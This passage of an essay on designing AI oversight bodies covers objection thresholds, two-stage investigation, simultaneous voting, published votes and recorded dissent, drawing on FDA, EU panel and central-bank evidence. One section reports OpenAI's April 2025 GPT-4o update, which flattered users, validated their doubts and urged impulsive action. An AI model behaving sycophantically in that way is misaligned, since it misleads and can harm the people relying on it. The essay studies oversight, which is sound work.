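Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*, and each term is the chance that exactly *j* members object.

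Now suppose there are seven members, each with a hit rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. That hit rate is about what individual reviewers managed in the NASA and usability studies. When there is a real problem, the chance that nobody objects is 0.7⁷, or 8%. The chance that exactly one member objects is 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or 25%. The chance that at least two object is therefore 67%.

| Objections needed for further review | Real problems caught | Harmless releases held up |
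|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 30% |
| 2 | 67% | 4% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 4 (a majority) | 13% | 0.02% |

Under majority rule, the seven members have a 13% chance of catching a problem, compared with 30% for any one of them alone. Majority voting does better than individual judgment when each member is right more than half the time, as with the three doctors earlier. When most members miss most problems, those who notice one are usually outvoted.

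The best threshold depends on what an objection leads to. Suppose again that 10 of every 100 releases have a serious flaw. If one objection is enough, the body catches about nine of the ten and holds up 27 of the 90 sound releases. If two are needed, it catches about seven and holds up four. Lowering the threshold from two to one adds roughly nine needless reviews for each extra flaw caught. That is a very good trade if a review takes a few days and the flaw could help someone make a virus, but a very bad one if each objection cancels the release.

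#### What correlated errors do to the figures

The table assumes that members judge independently, which real reviewers don't. Suppose half of the real problems are fairly visible, so each member objects to them 55% of the time. The other half are so obscure that each member objects only 5% of the time, no more than when nothing is wrong. The average hit rate is still 0.30, but a threshold of one now catches 65% of real problems instead of 92%, and a threshold of two catches 50%. A majority catches 30%, more than before, because the visible problems draw many objections, but it catches almost none of the obscure ones.

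False alarms can cluster too. If one harmless release in ten looks alarming, and each member objects to those releases 41% of the time but to other harmless releases only 1% of the time, the average false-alarm rate is still 5%. A body that requires two objections then holds up 9% of harmless releases, about twice the figure in the table. If all seven members always judge alike, the body catches 30% of problems and holds up 5% of harmless releases, however many objections it requires.

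Members chosen to complement one another overlap less in the problems they notice than they would by chance. If seven members each notice 30 of 100 problems, they make 210 observations in total. If these are spread as evenly as possible, two members notice each of 90 problems and three notice each of the other ten. The body then catches all 100 problems if it requires one or two members to notice a problem, ten if it requires three, and none if it requires a majority.

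The better the appointing committee has done its job, the more damage a high threshold does. In the seat plan for a five-person body, the mixed group covered all seven types of problem, but for five of them only one member would notice. If the charter requires two objections and no member persuades a colleague to object, the mixed group can act on only two types, the same number as the body of four alignment researchers and an engineer.

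### A low bar to investigate and a higher one to stop

A body doesn't have to use the same threshold for looking into a problem as for blocking a release. It could work in two stages:

1. Any one member can start an investigation by writing down a specific concern, and the release waits.
2. Someone with access to the company's systems checks the concern by a fixed date and reports to every member.
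3. The members vote again, and the release stops if three of the seven object.

How well this works depends on how much the investigation finds. The figures below assume that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.05, that the second vote is independent of the first, and that members still judge independently of one another.

| Hit rate after the investigation | Real problems stopped if it takes three objections | If it takes four |
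|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 91% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 71% | 46% |
| 0.30 (members learned nothing) | 32% | 12% |

The three-objection rule stops only about one harmless release in a thousand. Setting the second threshold at three rather than four makes little difference if investigations are thorough, but a large one if the company limits what investigators can see, as OpenAI has.

The drawback is that the body would have to investigate about 36 of every 100 releases. Requiring a specific, checkable concern should reduce that number. If it lowered each member's false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.02, the body would investigate 13% of harmless releases instead of 30%. A member who objects to everything could still overload the body, so a charter might ask a member to find a seconder after, say, five investigations in a row have turned up nothing.

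Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could commission an outside audit or a red team, and that it might have the power to veto a release or at least delay it. The board could use the power to delay at the first stage and the veto at the second. At the second vote, it could also choose a staged release, which Schuett and colleagues describe and OpenAI used for GPT-2. In a staged release, a company puts out a smaller model first and the larger ones only if nobody misuses it badly.

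The charter should also settle what happens if the investigation is late. If the release goes ahead by default on the due date, a company can secure it by answering questions slowly.

#### The graded thresholds of the EU panel

The EU's scientific panel already has something like this. Under the European Commission's regulation, what the panel can do depends on how many of its members agree:

| Action | Support needed | On the full panel of 60 |
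|---|---|---|
| Ask the chair for a public hearing with outside parties | Three members | 3 |
| Request information from an AI company through the AI Office | One third of members | 20 |
| Send the AI Office a formal alert about a model | A simple majority of members | 31 |

The sequence is sensible, but it requires the support of too many members. Asking a company for documents, the obvious first step when somebody is worried, takes 20 members, and only the member leading an assigned task can make the request. The chair can also decline to hold a hearing. If each of the 60 members independently had a 30% chance of spotting a problem, the chance that a majority of at least 31 would spot it is less than one in a thousand.

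An alert therefore depends almost entirely on members persuading one another, and they have had little time together so far. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

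The Commission requires a majority because an alert can have serious consequences for a company. But an alert only obliges the AI Office to decide whether to act. That is closer to starting an investigation than to stopping a release, so a lower threshold would be enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An objection can also fail because no rule requires anyone to act on it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

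Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model to catch problems the tests don't detect, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off.

The hands-on testers who raised concerns were closer to the truth than the test results were, but their warning was vague. Some were mainly concerned about the change in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It relied on the good test results over a few people's unease, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

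The good results were also weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. OpenAI also measures these ratings in its A/B tests. The company had therefore trained the model partly to win users' approval and then taken their approval as a sign that the model was good, so the errors of the training method and the test were correlated.

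A tester's report that a model "feels off" probably doesn't justify cancelling a launch, but it does justify spending two days finding out why. Under a two-stage rule, one tester's unease would have started an investigation, in which someone could have given the model a series of bad ideas and counted how many it praised. OpenAI's process seems to have offered only a choice between launching and not launching, so the testers' unease was bound to be overruled.

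We should be a bit careful with hindsight, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they expressed unease about every second model, ignoring them was more reasonable than it now appears. The testers were also employees, not members of an oversight body.

OpenAI then changed the process, saying it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, a trial phase for volunteers. It did not say how many testers must have doubts, or how strong those doubts must be, to block a launch, so the same argument could recur.

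OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. An oversight body whose charter covers only major new models would not have reviewed it.

### Voting in turn or all at once

A natural way to vote after a discussion is to go round the table, as the committees that advise the FDA, the American drug regulator, did until 2007. In 1999 the chair of one such committee called for votes on the painkiller Vioxx, beginning with Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, amid a major controversy over its risks.

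When members vote aloud in turn, voting first is uncomfortable, but more harm may come from what economists call herding, in which later voters follow earlier ones. A member who leans towards "no" but has just heard four colleagues vote "yes" may reasonably suppose that they know something she doesn't. If she then votes "yes", the sixth member hears five votes in favour, although only four reflect the voter's own judgement.

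Herding is hard to measure because people also vote alike when the answer is obvious. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) addresses this by comparing FDA panel votes from before and after August 2007, when members switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. The simultaneous votes show how much experts agree when they can't see each other's choices, so extra agreement in the earlier votes suggests herding, especially if it follows the order of voting.

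Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. They estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that experts did so in 9% of the votes cast in turn.

In a simulation of evenly balanced questions, Newham and Midjord found that a herding rate of about 9% raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9% to 25%. One or two members giving way is enough to make a divided committee look certain. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% against 38%), so an AI oversight body that brings in a virologist for a single release should probably not ask her to vote last.

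#### Better discussion before the vote

Chan and Markou think herding is less than half of the explanation. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, they studied the transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings between 1999 and 2016, and argue that the change from voting in turn to voting simultaneously improved the discussion before the vote. A member who knows she will hear everyone's reasons as they vote in turn can sit back during the discussion. If she has to vote at the same time as everyone else, she has to find out before the vote what the others know.

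Chan and Markou measured how broad each meeting's discussion was with a program that maps words by meaning, placing similar words close together, and calculated how widely the meeting's words were spread. After the change, discussions were broader, and members directed more of their questions to one another and shared the speaking time more evenly. In their analysis, the broader discussion accounted for about 52% of the fall in unanimity, and the rest could have been chance.

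They also looked at what happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved:

| | Members voted in turn | Members voted together |
|---|---|---|
| Later withdrawn or discontinued for safety or efficacy reasons | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without the FDA's strongest warning, which it added later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| All new drugs that committees recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |

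The last row matters because a committee could avoid approving bad drugs by rejecting nearly everything, and these committees did not. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan says that decisions made by simultaneous voting are "more than twice as effective", but that claim is too strong. The comparison of withdrawals rests on eleven drugs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in later warnings is much more convincing, and it remained when Chan and Markou allowed for newer drugs having had less time for problems to emerge.

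The comparison has no control group, because every committee switched at once. The Vioxx scandal had made people more alert to safety, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest at about the same time. Chan and Markou adjusted for the conflicts and found similar results when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change. These checks help, but they can't rule out that the FDA was getting better at its job.

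#### What else the order affects

Urfalino and Costa (2010) point out in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* that the reform also separated voting from explaining. Members used to explain their votes as they cast them, so one member's remark could change how later members understood the question. On an AI oversight body, "Should the company release this model?" might become "Should it release this model if it fixes the filter first?" partway through the vote, and the recorded total would then combine answers to two different questions.

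Members' speaking order can matter even when they all vote at once. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that on one FDA panel for medical devices, members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even when votes were simultaneous. Simple herding would have produced the opposite pattern, since late voters would have joined the majority. Whatever the cause, a chair can vary who speaks first.

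An AI oversight body can easily copy all of this. Each member writes down a vote, the chair reveals all the votes at once, and then each member explains their vote. If an explanation contains a fact that others hadn't heard, any member should be able to ask for a second vote.

### Who should see the votes

Members of the FDA's committees vote simultaneously, and after the count each member states her vote aloud for the record. The FDA rejects secret ballots in its guidance because it thinks people should be able to link each opinion to the expert who holds it.

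Urfalino and Costa find it remarkable that nobody seriously proposed secret voting, even critics who thought drug companies had too much influence over the members. They write that the case for open voting has not changed since antiquity: people who vote in public are less likely to act on bad motives. They quote the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who agreed that voting should generally be open so that public opinion would hold voters to their duty, but made an exception for voters whom openness would put at the mercy of some private interest. On an AI oversight body, Bentham's reasoning supports open votes for most outside members and secret votes for the company's own employees. Secrecy protects an employee only if it is compulsory, because her manager can ask her to reveal her vote if the rules allow it.

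Publishing a body's discussions is riskier than publishing its votes. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members discovered that transcripts of their meetings still existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals.

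Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to track which subjects each member of the same committee raised. They expected that publicity might make less experienced members both prepare better and conform more, since those members had more of a reputation still to make. They found signs of both effects, and a measure of how much members influenced the discussion suggested that the benefit of better preparation was larger than the harm from conformity.

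The two studies are compatible, because people who know that others will read their words both prepare more and take fewer risks. The second effect is harmful in a body that exists to hear half-formed worries, because people don't want to see remarks like "this feels slightly off" in print under their own names. A reasonable compromise is to publish the votes and written reasons but keep the discussion private. The Bank of England's outside members dissented even though their votes were published.

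### Keeping a minority's view on the record

A recorded vote of five to two shows that two members objected, but not why. There are several ways to preserve more than that:

| Method | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written minority opinion | The objectors' reasons and evidence | Management may never read it |
| Note of lasting differences in a joint report | The fact that experts disagree | Often optional, and easy to water down |
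| Formal alert | A warning that an authority has to process | A minority can't issue one if it takes a majority |
| Duty on management to answer | The company's reasons for going ahead | The answer can be empty |

The International AI Safety Report uses the second method. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, takes advice from a panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The panel's procedures, which appear in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), call for members to work towards consensus and allow the report to note dissenting views where differences persist. Because noting dissent is optional, a dissenter may still have to bargain over whether her view appears and in what words. On an oversight body, it would be better if any member had the right to attach a page to the decision and nobody else could edit that page.

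That page is more useful if it contains a prediction that people can check later, such as "The filter will fail within three months against requests split into innocent-looking parts." If the prediction turns out right, the body learns whose warnings deserve more attention. It can't learn this from a statement like "I am uncomfortable with this release," because no later event could show that statement to be wrong.

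#### Dissent can weaken advice

Recording disagreement can reduce the influence of a body that only advises. In the sample that Chan and Markou studied, the FDA followed 97.4% of its advisory committees' unanimous recommendations but only 81.8% of majority ones. Part of the gap must come from easy cases, where the committee and the agency would have agreed anyway. But a chief executive who wants to ignore a warning will find it easier to do so if two members have written that the danger is exaggerated.

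Members may therefore feel pressure to agree so that management takes their advice more seriously. Giving in seems wrong, because if a body reports unanimity whenever it wants to be heard, management will soon learn to discount its unanimous votes. The members can still agree that the company should investigate, even if they disagree about whether to stop the release.

#### Making management answer

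Decision-makers may reject even clear advice. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, despite clear opposition from its advisory committee. Goizueta Business School reports that three advisers resigned in protest and that the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug by the start of 2024. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* cites a survey of more than 400 current and former members of FDA advisory committees in which 95% wanted to keep voting.

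A duty to answer is a modest remedy for advisory bodies. The company may reject an objection, but it must first say so in writing and give its reasons. The EU's rules impose only part of this duty on the AI Office. The Office has two weeks to process an alert, but if it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives. The Office has to give the panel its reasons for refusing a request for information, but the regulation doesn't require reasons for the more serious refusal, closing an alert without taking any action.

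A few lines in an AI company's charter could require management to answer each written objection before a release, stating either what it has changed or what evidence shows the objection is wrong. The reply would go to every member of the oversight body and to the company's directors, and the objector would then record whether it had answered her point. A determined chief executive could still go ahead with the release, but could not later claim that nobody had understood the warning. In the case of OpenAI's staff and the Hugging Face hack, outsiders could not tell whether executives had missed the danger or accepted it, and a written reply would have let them tell which.

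### Why a body's dissent rate is a poor measure of its quality

Outsiders are likely to judge an oversight body by counting its dissents, because these are often the only figures available. They may take frequent dissent as a sign of independence and assume that a body with no dissents approves whatever it is given.

The seven members in the earlier example each have a hit rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If 10 of every 100 releases are flawed, at least one member will object to about 36 of the 100. Seven people who don't read the file and each object at random to one release in sixteen will also produce at least one objection to about 36. The two bodies have the same dissent rate, but the first objects to 92% of the flawed releases and the second to 36%.

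The dissent rate also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the members. The FDA's committees were unanimous far less often when the agency changed how they voted. A company that shows the body its plans early and fixes what members complain about will face few objections at the final vote. If the virologist convinces all six of her colleagues that a release is dangerous, the minutes show a unanimous decision to stop it, so her warning isn't counted as dissent even though it succeeded.

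Members may also dissent to protect themselves. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers committees whose members care both about what the committee decides and about having personally voted for the right option. In a large committee, a single vote seldom changes the result, so the personal motive can determine how members vote. For example, a member who expects more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one may object just to have the objection on record.

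Tracking what happens to each objection is more informative. An outsider with access to the records could count how many objections led to an investigation, how many of those investigations confirmed the problem, and how many releases changed as a result. To find the problems that nobody raised, someone also has to review the flaws discovered after release and check whether any member had mentioned them in the meeting or in private notes. The body needs different members if nobody had mentioned them, and a lower threshold for acting on concerns or better discussion if somebody had.

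Serious flaws should be rare, so a body might wait years to see enough of them to judge how well it catches them. It can find out sooner by having someone occasionally add a file with a planted flaw to its ordinary work, much as airport security managers send fake weapons through their own scanners. The members would know that these tests happen but not when, and the chair would reveal each test before the company acted on their decision.
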